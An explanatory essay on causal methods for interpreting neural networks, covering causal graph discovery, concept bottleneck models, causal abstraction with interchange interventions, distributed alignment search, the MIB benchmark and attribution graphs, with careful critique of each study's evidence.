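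The no-cancellation assumption is that variables don't look unrelated merely because one influences the other along paths that cancel out. (Papers on causal discovery call this "faithfulness", but it is unrelated to the faithfulness of an explanation.) Suppose legs raise the pedestrian score by 2 directly, but also activate a "bicycle" concept that lowers the score by 2. Legs and score then look unrelated, and the algorithm removes the arrow between them. Exact cancellation is unlikely if the strengths of the two influences are arbitrary. That argument is weaker for a network, because training adjusts all the weights together and could well make one part cancel another.

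The tests can also go wrong when two concepts have the same value on every photograph. Each concept makes the other redundant, so the tests may remove both concepts' links to the output.

### What a network makes easier

The number of possible graphs grows extremely fast, which makes it impossible to check them all. In a feed-forward network, where signals pass only from earlier layers to later ones, the order of the variables is known and the number falls considerably:

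| Variables | Possible graphs | Graphs that respect a known order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 8 |
| 5 | 29,281 | 1,024 |
| 10 | about 4 × 10¹⁸ | about 3.5 × 10¹³ |

A known order reduces the search by more than that, because a program can choose each variable's parents separately. For ten variables, it has to compare only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 sets of parents. The known order also removes the ambiguity between a chain and a fork.

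A program can also intervene to test whether one concept directly influences a later one. It can change the first concept while holding the other earlier concepts fixed, and repeat this on many photographs. In the bicycle example, this would reveal the direct effect of 2 that the cancellation hid.

Hidden common causes are a problem only because the concepts summarize the network's activations. A few concept variables leave out most of what the network computes, and anything they leave out can influence two of them at once. Recording every activation would leave no hidden variables inside the network.

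### What the graph is a graph of

The same algorithm can produce a graph of causes in the world or a graph of causes in the network, depending on the data. *Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the two graphs differ. A network might predict heart attacks well by using lung cancer to infer that a person smokes, then using smoking to predict a heart attack. The network's graph then has an arrow from lung cancer to smoking, even though in the world smoking causes lung cancer.

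Both graphs can be correct, but confusing them leads to false predictions. A doctor who mistook the network's graph for the medical one would expect curing lung cancer to make people stop smoking. An engineer who made the opposite mistake would wrongly expect the network's estimate of lung cancer to change when someone overwrites its value for smoking. Everyone knows enough about smoking to avoid the doctor's mistake, but it would be easy to make with less familiar variables.

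### A graph of features and predictions

Researchers can learn a graph without looking inside the network. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) take images that people have annotated with features such as "curved beak", add the network's prediction for each image, and learn a graph over the features and the prediction. They use FCI, which is related to the PC algorithm but allows for hidden common causes. The only background knowledge they impose is that the prediction can't influence what is in the image.

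FCI can connect a feature to the prediction in three ways. An ordinary arrow means the feature is a cause. A double-headed arrow means the two share a hidden cause and the feature has no influence on the prediction. An arrow with a small circle at its tail means the data are consistent with either explanation or a mixture of both.

They tried this first on 5,000 artificial images containing vertical bars, horizontal bars, circles and rectangles. Each image had a random yes-or-no label, and the probability of "yes" was 38% for an image with neither a vertical bar nor a circle, 78% with only a circle, 88% with only a vertical bar and 98% with both. Rectangles had no effect on the label, but they were correlated with it because they were more common in images with circles. The researchers trained a network on the images and then ran FCI without the information about circles.

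FCI nevertheless found a double-headed arrow between rectangles and the prediction. Among images that match on vertical bars, horizontal bars are unrelated to the prediction, although they are related to rectangles. If rectangles influenced the prediction, horizontal bars would be related to it too. The prediction can't affect whether an image contains rectangles, so something hidden must influence both, in this case the circles. FCI also correctly marked vertical bars as a possible cause.

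This neat demonstration compares the learned graph with how the researchers generated the labels, not with what the network does. The network's accuracy provides some evidence of what it does. Because the labels were partly random, even someone who knew the rule could predict only 81.4% of them, and always answering "yes" would score 75%. The network scored 81%, so it must have used both vertical bars and circles. Drawing rectangles into some images and running the network again would have shown directly whether they affected its output.

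Sani and colleagues then turned to two sets of real photographs. For a network that sorts birds into nine groups with 87% accuracy, they condensed 312 yes-or-no annotations into 26 features, because with too many features some combinations hardly ever occur. The 26 features and the prediction form 351 pairs, and because a test could hold up to four other variables fixed, each pair allows 15,276 different tests. With so many tests, some will give wrong results, and a wrongly removed link affects the tests that follow. They therefore repeated the analysis on 50 random resamples of the photographs and counted how often each feature came out as a cause or possible cause. Wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape did so most consistently.

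LIME and SHAP mostly highlighted the bird's body. They couldn't separate wing shape from wing pattern, which occupy the same pixels, so the graph is more informative if it is right. But the count includes arrows with a circle at the tail, which don't rule out a common cause. A network that recognises birds by something else could still make predictions that correlate with wing shape, because the species determines both.

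The other images were 239 chest X-rays, about half of them from patients with pneumonia. FCI identified atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), infiltration and effusion (fluid around the lung) as likely causes of the network's diagnosis. Sani and colleagues found this reassuring because these conditions are relevant to pneumonia.

This is less reassuring given how the images were chosen. The features were findings from radiologists' reports, and the control images came from patients whose reports listed no findings, so every image with a finding came from a patient with pneumonia. The outputs of any network that separates the two groups will therefore correlate with the findings that are common in pneumonia, even if the network relies on the type of scanner.

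Sani and colleagues name validation as a main limitation and suggest testing their graphs on realistically edited images. In one case they describe, a crude edit was enough. Google's image-labelling service had labelled a thermometer "gun" in a photograph of a dark-skinned hand, and when someone recoloured the hand beige, the label became "monocular". Like their method, this test requires only the network's outputs. Learning from existing predictions is most useful when an auditor can't submit new images or when nobody can edit the feature convincingly.

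### A graph from a transformer's attention

*Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov, 2023) compares the attention layers inside a transformer to a simple causal model. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, represents each word by a list of numbers. An attention layer computes each word's new representation as a weighted average of values computed from all the words. In the causal model, each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus some noise of its own. Each variable can therefore also be written as a weighted sum of noise terms, which has the same form as attention, and the weights measure total effects along all paths.

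Suppose a short film review contains the words "pizza" and "bad", followed by a marker from whose representation the network reads off whether the review is positive or negative. The last attention layer has these invented weights:

| New representation of | Weight on "pizza" | Weight on "bad" | Weight on the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pizza" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "bad" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| the marker | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

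Someone who reads attention weights as importance would conclude that "pizza" matters as much as "bad". Rohekar and colleagues instead compute how the representations are correlated. Write A for the table of weights and Aᵀ for the same table with rows and columns swapped. The covariances are

C = A Aᵀ

and dividing each entry by the square roots of the two variances gives the correlations. They are 0.71 between "pizza" and "bad", 0.58 between "bad" and the marker, and 0.41 between "pizza" and the marker. The partial correlation measures what is left of the last of these when "bad" is held fixed. Its numerator is 0.41 − 0.71 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding. The algorithm therefore removes the link between "pizza" and the marker.

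The table fits a chain from "pizza" through "bad" to the marker, in which each step passes on half of the previous value. The weight of 0.25 on "pizza" is its total effect along this chain, 0.5 × 0.5.

This calculation takes only one run of the network and no new training, and it gives a separate graph for every text. The authors use a structure-learning algorithm that allows for hidden common causes, and they prove that, under their assumptions, the true graph is among those consistent with the result. The assumptions include that causal effects don't cancel each other out and that the network's final representation of each word identifies that word.

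The formula for C also requires the values that enter the layer to be uncorrelated and have equal variance. Rohekar and colleagues justify this with the central limit theorem, but that theorem describes the shape of a sum's distribution and doesn't make correlated values uncorrelated. Earlier layers have already mixed information between words, so we should expect correlations. If the values of "pizza" and the marker had a correlation of 0.5, the partial correlation in the example would be 0.38 instead of zero, and the link would stay.

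Their theorem also concerns the real-world process that produced the text, not the network. To explain the network's output, the researchers add a search. It starts with the marker, collects small sets of words connected to it in the graph, removes each set from the text and runs the network again. It stops as soon as the classification changes.

One test compared the graph-based method with two methods that add words in order of attention, using film reviews and BERT, a language model from 2018. For reviews of 20 tokens, the graph-based explanations averaged 2.8 tokens, and those of the other methods averaged 3.6 and 5.5. For reviews of 60 tokens, the averages were 3.5, 6.4 and 13.1. Another test used a film recommender, where each explanation is a set of films the user had watched. The graph gave a smaller set than plain attention for about a quarter of sessions and a larger one for about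 a tenth.

Each of these explanations identifies words whose removal changed the network's answer, and that would be true even if the graph were wrong. The graph only determines where the search looks first, and short explanations are weak evidence that its arrows are right. Part of the advantage may come from the search itself, which builds up from single words and tries several sets, whereas the attention methods keep adding words to one set. Giving the attention methods the same search would show how much the graph contributes.

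A graph of the network's own reasoning has to match the network's outputs. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) requires a graph that explains a single input to reproduce the network's output on every version of that input with some parts masked. An input of 20 words has about a million such versions.

### Networks built around a learned graph

A designer can make the causal graph part of the network instead of fitting a graph to a finished network. This approach starts from the concept bottleneck model, which predicts named concepts from an image and then predicts the label from the concepts alone. In the standard version, the concepts don't influence one another and all of them influence the label directly. An explanation from such a model can mislead. If both "smoking" and "cough" point to "lung cancer", a reader may think suppressing a cough lowers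 the risk of cancer.

Dominici and colleagues let concepts depend on one another. Their network holds two copies of every concept and predicts each concept in one copy from the other concepts in the second, which avoids circularity. They report that it predicts as well as networks without this structure. When a person corrects a wrongly predicted concept, the predictions that depend on it also improve.

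In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) try to learn a graph that matches causes in the world. A search algorithm first starts without arrows, adds those that most improve the fit to the data, then removes any whose removal improves it further. This leaves the direction of some links undetermined, as with the chain and the fork. For each of these links, the program then retrieves relevant documents and asks a language model whether either concept influences the other and, if so, in which direction. It asks ten times and takes the most frequent answer.

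To test this, they generated data from published graphs with known arrows. The table counts the wrong arrows in each learned graph:

| Published graph | True arrows | Standard bottleneck | Search alone | Search and language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (lung disease) | 8 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs (proteins in cells) | 17 | 23 | 17 | 7 |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 46 | 78 | 13 | 10 |
| Insurance (car insurance) | 52 | 74 | 19 | 18 |
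| Hailfinder (weather) | 66 | 117 | 22 | 22 |

Most of the accuracy comes from the search. On the two largest graphs, the language model corrected at most one arrow. It made a large difference on Sachs, but there the researchers supplied the documents themselves, apparently including the paper that the graph comes from. The other graphs have also been public for decades, so a language model may have been trained on them. Looking up known causes is a legitimate way to build a network, but these results don't show that the method would find causes that nobody has written down.

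The networks built on the learned graphs were about as accurate as ordinary ones. For example, their accuracy was 80.5% on chest X-rays and 58.1% on bird photographs, compared with 80.0% and 60.3% for ordinary networks.

### When the image bypasses the graph

In such a network, the graph seems to describe both the world and the part of the network that computes each concept from its parents in the graph. It doesn't cover the earlier part, which has to recognise the concepts in the image. De Felice and colleagues show the consequence in an experiment on coloured digits.

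The task was to decide whether a digit is odd or even. In the training images all the odd digits were green, so the search linked colour to parity. The language model correctly removed this link, because colour does not affect whether a number is odd. The finished graph has one arrow, from number to parity. The test images reversed the colours, so that the even digits were green. The network failed on them because it had learned to use colour when recognising the number, and the networks it was compared with failed too.

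A reader of this graph would wrongly conclude that recolouring a digit can't change the network's answer. Even intervening on the network's colour concept would have confirmed this false belief, because setting the concept to its true value made no difference. The graph was still useful, because replacing the network's guess at the number with the true number raised its accuracy on parity to about 90%, a larger improvement than any competing method achieved.

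Information from the image can also bypass the graph through the weights. Each concept is a weighted sum of its parents, but another network computes new weights for each input. De Felice and colleagues say this design keeps accuracy high when concepts are missing. When they removed some concepts from the Asia data, a standard bottleneck's accuracy fell from 71.2% to 56.0%, while their network's fell only from 71.4% to 70.8%. Information about the missing concepts must have reached the output by a route that the graph doesn't show.

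This matters for their test of fairness, in which a biased manager counts only attractive applicants as qualified. The graph runs from "attractive" to "qualified" to "should be hired". When the researchers fixed "qualified" at one value, the effect of "attractive" on hiring fell to zero, whereas in three competing designs it stayed between 12 and 22 percentage points. The effect had to be zero because fixing "qualified" closes the only path in the graph between the two. But the test changes the network's concept "attractive" and not the applicant's face, which can still influence the weights. To check this, an auditor would have to alter the face in the photograph and run the network again. *Causal Inference with Deep Causal Graphs* (2020) warns that people could use a wrong causal graph to conceal a system's bias, but in a network of this kind, a graph that correctly describes the world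 could conceal it too.

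## Checking a causal explanation against the network, small or large

A causal graph predicts what a network will output after an intervention, so anyone who can overwrite the network's activations can test the graph. If the graph contains the variable "head", some part of the network should carry the same information, and changing that part should change the output as the graph predicts. A graph that passes this test for all its variables is a causal abstraction of the network.

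Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, start from the same problem as Harradon and colleagues, that a complete list of weights and activations doesn't help a person understand the network. A simple algorithm would help if it is an accurate simplification of the network, and the theory of causal abstraction defines when it is.

### Swapping part of one calculation into another

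*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the test with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. A person might add a and b first, then c. The hypothesis is that the network does the same, so some of its activations should hold the intermediate sum S = a + b.

To test this, a researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records the activations that supposedly hold S. The researcher then runs it on (1, 2, 3) but overwrites those activations with the recorded ones, a swap called an interchange intervention. If the hypothesis is right, the network now adds 9 and 3 and outputs 12 instead of the usual 6.

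Checking the network's sums could not have shown this. Here are two invented networks that always add correctly:

| Network | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output for (1, 2, 3) | Output after swapping unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | a + b | c | 6 | 12 |
| Y | a | b + c | 6 | 9 |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that turn out as predicted. If a, b and c are digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs to try. Network X scores 100%. Network Y matches the prediction only when both inputs have the same b, so it scores 10%. A false hypothesis scores higher when the network has only two possible answers, because half of the swaps may match by chance.

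The general condition is that intervening and translating give the same result in either order:

τ(N_i(x)) = C_τ(i)(τ(x))

N_i(x) is the state of the network on input x after intervention i, C is the causal model, and τ (tau) translates activations into the causal model's variables. To compute the left side for the adding network, we overwrite the activations and read off the result. To compute the right side, we set S to 9 and do the sum.

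An older technique, probing, trains a small model to read a variable such as S from the activations. Geiger and colleagues object that a probe can find information the network never uses. A swap has to change the output, so it seems to avoid this problem, though not entirely, as a later example shows.

They applied the method to networks that label the logical relation between two sentences, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". A program had generated the labels by combining relations between words into relations between phrases, so its steps could serve as the causal model. The language model BERT labeled 88% of the difficult test pairs correctly, and an older type of network labeled 46% correctly. Swaps showed that BERT partly followed the program's steps but gave no evidence that the older network did.

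### Searching for a variable

In network X, one unit holds S, but networks often spread a variable over many units. In another adding network, for example, two units might hold 2S − c and S + 2c, with an output of (unit 1 + 3 × unit 2) / 5, which equals S + c. The units hold 3 and 9 on (1, 2, 3), and 12 and 21 on (4, 5, 6). If a unit held S, replacing its value on the first input with its value on the second would change the output to 9 + 3 = 12. Swapping unit 1 gives 7.8 and swapping unit 2 gives 13.2, so neither unit holds S.

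The two units still encode S, along a diagonal. If we plot their activations and rotate the axes by about 27 degrees, one new axis measures only S and the other only c. Swapping the position along the S axis changes the activations to 15 and 15, and the output is (15 + 45) / 5 = 12.

Distributed alignment search finds such axes automatically. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) start with a random rotation of one layer's activations. They swap values along some of the rotated axes, compare the network's output with the causal model's prediction, and adjust the rotation, but not the network's weights, to reduce the difference. The researcher still has to supply the causal model and choose the layer and the number of axes for each variable.

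Their main test used a small network that receives four objects and decides whether the first two match each other in the same way as the last two. It should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. They tested three hypotheses about its intermediate steps, with these results for the first layer:

| What the network computes first | Distributed alignment search | Best group of whole neurons |
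|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.50 |

These are the best scores over several settings and three runs, and Geiger and colleagues measured them on the same examples they used to find the rotation. The gap between the first two hypotheses and the third is still convincing. The second hypothesis is a less detailed version of the first, so it scores nearly as high. A high score therefore doesn't mean a hypothesis includes everything the network computes at that point.

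A causal model with a perfect score may still misdescribe what the network stores. In a second experiment, BERT had to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs in one word, such as "car" instead of "taxi". A causal model with one variable for whether the first word implies the second, and one for whether the sentences contain "not", scored 100% in the ninth layer. But the researchers could split the activations matched to the first variable almost perfectly into one part for each word. The score alone would have suggested that BERT had already compared the words, but it had stored the two words themselves, and the relation between them could be worked out later.

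### Training a network to fit the causal model

Developers can also use the same comparison to train the network. In interchange intervention training, the method in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), they first choose which activations should hold S. The training program then swaps those activations from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) and adjusts the network's weights whenever the output differs from 12.

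*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses this method for people with type 1 diabetes. According to the paper, a causal model is guaranteed to be an abstraction of the network once the error on the swaps reaches zero, but the results can depend on which activations are chosen to hold each variable.

The guarantee covers only swaps like those in training. In the coloured-digit experiment of De Felice and colleagues, every odd digit in the training images was green, so a swap meant to change the number from odd to even would also change the colour. A network could store colour where the developer wanted the number, get every such swap right, and fail when someone reverses the colours.

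This method is useful to a developer who can retrain the network. It doesn't explain a network already in use, because retraining replaces that network with a different one.

### Maps that fit almost any hypothesis

Even with a simple rotation, a hypothesis can pass the test merely because the swap uses information that the network ignores. An adding network might have one unit that holds a + b + c and a second that holds a + b − c, and output only the value of the first. Half the sum of the two units is a + b, and a swap along that diagonal turns 6 into 12, as the hypothesis predicts. The swap also gives the predicted result for every other pair of inputs. But we could delete the second unit without changing any of the network's outputs, and then no swap would produce 12.

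The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the translation between activations and variables to be a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the translation can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart and that, for each output, every layer has some state that can produce it.

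An extreme case shows why. If every input leaves a unique pattern of activations, a flexible map can identify the input from the pattern. It can then compute what the algorithm would output after the swap and write in a pattern that makes the network produce that answer. The map is then computing the algorithm's result itself, and the network only has to turn that result into an output.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The hypothesis was that the model first works out whether the names repeat in the same order or in reverse. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only those with 160 million or more learned the task. With a flexible map, the hypothesis scored 100% on untrained models of every size, whose weights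 were still random. Those models couldn't do the task, so they certainly weren't using an algorithm for it.

The first of two good replies is to allow only rotations. In the 410-million-parameter model, the score for rotations rose during training along with the model's own performance, whereas the score for the most flexible map was near 100% from the start. Sutter and colleagues feel that this favours rotations but admit that they can't justify this formally. Some networks also seem to store certain variables in ways that no rotation can isolate, so a researcher who allows only rotations would miss them. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may perform part of the computation credited to the model.

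The other reply is to test the map on new material. The flexible map scored poorly on sentences with names that had not appeared in training, apparently because it had memorised how to handle particular names. This reply is strong in practice but weaker in principle, because the maps did work on new sentences with familiar names. The test material has to differ from the training material in a way that matters for the task, and the researcher has to think of that difference.

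Another check that takes little compute is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. Geiger and colleagues did this in 2023 for the matching task. In small random networks the search could not raise the score above chance, which they took as evidence that it can't create new behaviour out of random structure. But it could raise the score in random networks with far more units than inputs. That is less reassuring, since the networks people most want to explain have a great many units.

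### Many explanations that pass

Restricting the map still leaves more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to list the possible explanations. The task was "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute it. For example, a network could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or it could check that either the first is true without the second or the second is true without the first.

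One of their networks had two hidden layers of three units each. The researchers explained it in two ways:

- They started from an algorithm and looked for units that could hold its intermediate steps. They tried two algorithms and found 159 ways to place them that passed every swap, including some for each algorithm.
- They started from the network and looked for circuits, parts of it that compute the right answer when the rest is removed. There were 85 such circuits, and each could be read as a sequence of logical steps in about 536 ways on average.

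The number of explanations grew with the network. As the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four tasks.

"Exclusive or" has only four input combinations, so it is a very weak test. The adding network has a million possible swaps, and far fewer explanations would pass them all. Méloux and colleagues therefore also trained a larger network on handwritten zeros and ones. They examined only its last few layers, which had three units each, and found 3,209 circuits that worked on activations from real images. They concede that language models may behave differently but argue that someone should then show why the problem disappears.

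A person who wants to predict the output for an ordinary input can use any of these explanations, because they all give the same answer. The choice matters to an engineer who wants to edit the network. If one explanation places a step in the second unit and another places it in the third, the engineer needs to know which edit will have the intended effect, including on inputs outside the test. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different account.

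If two explanations predict the same output after every swap tried so far, a researcher can look for an input or an intervention on which they differ. This is feasible in small networks, but nobody can list the rival explanations for a large one, so a researcher will usually not know that there is anything to compare.

### States that no input produces

Harradon and colleagues worried that overwriting neurons could put a network into a state that no photograph would cause. Swaps reduce this risk because every value comes from a real input, though the combination of values may still be new. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes how distributed alignment search divides the rotated activations into one part for each variable and a remainder for activity that supposedly doesn't matter. A swap replaces one part with the same part from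 another input and leaves the rest unchanged.

This is harmless for the rotated adding network, because the swap moves its units to 15 and 15, the values they would have on the input (4, 5, 3). But in a pedestrian detector trained on photographs where heads and legs always appear together, swapping in "no head" from an empty street leaves the network with legs and no head, a state it has never been in. Its output may then depend on connections that have no effect on normal photographs.

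Such errors can make a true hypothesis fail. For example, if the network keeps a second copy of S and checks that the two copies agree, swapping only one of them will disturb the output. Such errors can also make a false hypothesis pass, if the swap activates a dormant pathway that happens to give the predicted answer. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over this second possibility. Critics of distributed alignment search argued that it can misrepresent the network's mechanism, and its defenders replied, among other things, that the explanation still lets people predict and control the output.

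That defence is fair if the goal is control, but poor if a user wants to know why the network made a decision on its own, without intervention. In that case, a researcher can often check the swap by making the input it is meant to imitate. For example, they could paint out the pedestrian's head, run the detector on the edited photograph, and compare its activations with those after the swap. If the two sets of activations differ greatly, the result of the swap deserves less weight.

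### Testing hypotheses about language models

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied causal abstraction to the language model Alpaca. Ordinary distributed alignment search requires trying different numbers of axes for each variable, so larger layers require more searches. In the Alpaca study, the program learned this number along with the rotation. For a layer with 4,000 activations and a causal model with two variables, that could replace up to 8,000 searches with two.

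Studies at that time used different tasks and measures, so their results were hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a common test for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reconstruct the algorithms inside networks. Its models range from GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) to Llama-3.1 (8 billion).

One part of the benchmark measures how well different methods locate a variable researchers have specified. For multiple-choice science questions, the hypothesis is that the model first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the right answer to one question is the fourth option, labelled D, and the right answer to another is the second, labelled X. If a researcher swaps the position from the second question into the first, the model should answer B, but if the researcher swaps in the letter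 instead, it should answer X.

The hypothesis is that the model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. If so, 17 + 25 requires a carry, and replacing the model's internal "carry" state with the "no carry" state from 30 + 47 should change its answer from 42 to 32.

The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy of distributed alignment search, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

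| Variable | Gemma-2 (2 billion parameters) | Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, easy science questions | 76% (88%) | 74% (84%) |
| Letter of the answer, easy science questions | 88% (94%) | 88% (99%) |
| Carried one, two-digit addition | 31% (35%) | 54% (65%) |

The hypothesis about science questions does well in both models, but the one about addition does not, even though Llama adds correctly 96% of the time. Llama may not carry digits the way people do, or it may carry them in a form that a rotation can't isolate or at a position outside the few that the researchers searched. A low score is evidence only against the combination of a hypothesis and a location, so more searching could always change the result.

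Mueller and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders. Like the autoencoders of Harradon and colleagues, these learn concepts from activations without a hypothesis, but they learn many more concepts than the layer has activations, and only a few of those concepts are active at a time. Selecting among the learned concepts worked no better than selecting among single neurons, and for the position of the answer it worked worse in both models. A concept learned this way may be easy for a person to name and still not match a step in the causal model.

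*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition based on this benchmark, in which non-linear methods were substantially better at finding the variables. Given the work of Sutter and colleagues, such gains need checking, because a more flexible map can score higher even when we learn nothing more about the model. The benchmark has some protection against this, because its hidden test set for the task of completing a sentence with a name contains names that don't appear in the public data, and flexible maps had failed on unseen names.

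A limitation that matters more for users is that the scores measure only how well the hypotheses explain right answers. The researchers excluded any case in which the model got the original or the altered question wrong. But people in the studies of Bayesian teaching already predicted most right answers without help and needed an explanation for the wrong ones.

### Finding circuits automatically

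All these tests need someone to supply a causal model. Méloux and colleagues note that there is no systematic method for choosing which algorithms to try. The method taught in school is an obvious candidate for addition, but there is no obvious candidate for recognising sarcasm.

Circuit discovery starts from the network instead. In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search for circuits, which researchers had done largely by hand. Such a program estimates how much each connection between the network's components contributes to a task, and the connections that contribute more than some threshold form the circuit.

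The other part of the MIB benchmark compares programs of this kind. To test a circuit, it leaves the circuit alone and replaces all other activity with activity from an altered input that has a different answer. It then measures m, how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the other one, and computes

faithfulness = (m of the circuit − m of an empty circuit) / (m of the whole model − m of an empty circuit)

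If the preference is 6 in the whole model, −2 with an empty circuit and 4 with the circuit, the faithfulness is (4 + 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.75. The program repeats this for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and averages the distance of faithfulness from 1 over the whole range of sizes, so a score of 0 is best. If circuits with at least 10% of the connections matched the model and smaller ones recovered nothing, the score would be about 0.1.

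The method that did best overall gave these scores:

| Task | GPT-2 Small | Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion) | Gemma-2 (2 billion) | Llama-3.1 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with the right name | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | | | | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice about colours | | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Easy science questions | | | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Hard science questions | | | | 0.22 |

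Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75. A few per cent of the connections seem enough for simple tasks, even in the largest model. Hard science questions need more, presumably because they draw on many kinds of knowledge.

The amount of computation a method needs determines whether it can be used at this scale. Measuring the exact effect of each connection takes a separate run of the model, so Mueller and colleagues could do this only for the two smallest models. The best method estimates all the effects from gradients in five steps, however many connections there are. It assumes that the effects of removing connections one at a time predict the effect of removing many together, which isn't always true.

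The researchers also built a small model whose circuit they knew in advance. They measured how well each method ranked the connections inside this circuit above the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The best method reached 0.81. Exact measurement of each connection reached only 0.28, although it had the best score for GPT-2 Small on the naming task. It took so long to run that the researchers used fewer examples, which may partly explain the low score. But a method that finds circuits with the right outputs in one model may pick the wrong connections in another, and nobody knows the correct connections in a real language model.

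A circuit also shows only where a calculation happens. Someone still has to work out what each component does, and this step seems to leave a lot of room for error, since Méloux and colleagues found 536 interpretations per circuit in their tiny networks.

### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) try to find the variables and the arrows together. They train a second set of units, called features, to reproduce the output of the layers that process each token separately. Only about a hundred features are active for each token, and many respond to something a person can name. The researchers then graph how the active features influence one another and the next token for a single prompt.

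They used up to 10 million features for a small model with 18 layers and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. They say the training takes significant resources up front, but they can then reuse the trained features for every prompt they study.

In one example, the prompt introduces "The National Digital Analytics Group" and ends with an open bracket and the letter N. The model continues with "DAG". The simplified graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote its first letter in the right place, and from there to the output. Harradon and colleagues wanted a causal graph with variables that people can understand. This graph is close to that, but it describes a far larger network and didn't need a causal model supplied in advance.

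To test how much of the model's behaviour these graphs account for, the researchers replaced the original layers throughout the small model with the features. The resulting model predicted the same next token as the original for 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set left out prompts on which the original model was wrong or very sure of itself, so the figure would be different for ordinary text. It is also not the share of prompts that anyone could explain, because a person may be unable to follow the graph even when the tokens match.

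For each graph, the program adds corrections for whatever the features miss on that prompt. The output then matches the model's exactly, but only because of these corrections. The program also takes the model's attention as given, so the graph shows what information moves from one word to another but not why it moves. "National" has hardly any influence in the acronym graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that its main influence is on attention, which the graph leaves out.

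A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Removing the less important features typically makes it ten times smaller but loses 20% of the explained behaviour. The smaller graph may still have hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows, so the researchers group similar features, name the groups, and draw a simplified version by hand. The names are a matter of judgement, as they were for the bird heads and pedestrian outlines in the work of Harradon and colleagues.

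Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that draws such graphs for popular open-weight models, so other researchers can check the graphs against the original models. These checks matter because the features could reproduce a model's outputs by a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs by strengthening or weakening a feature in the original model and observing what else changed. They report that the results generally agreed qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations.

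Once someone has named the parts of a simplified graph, researchers could test it the same way as the adding network. They could record the activity for "Medical" in "The National Medical Analytics Group" and put it in place of the activity for "Digital". If the graph is right, the model should write "MAG".
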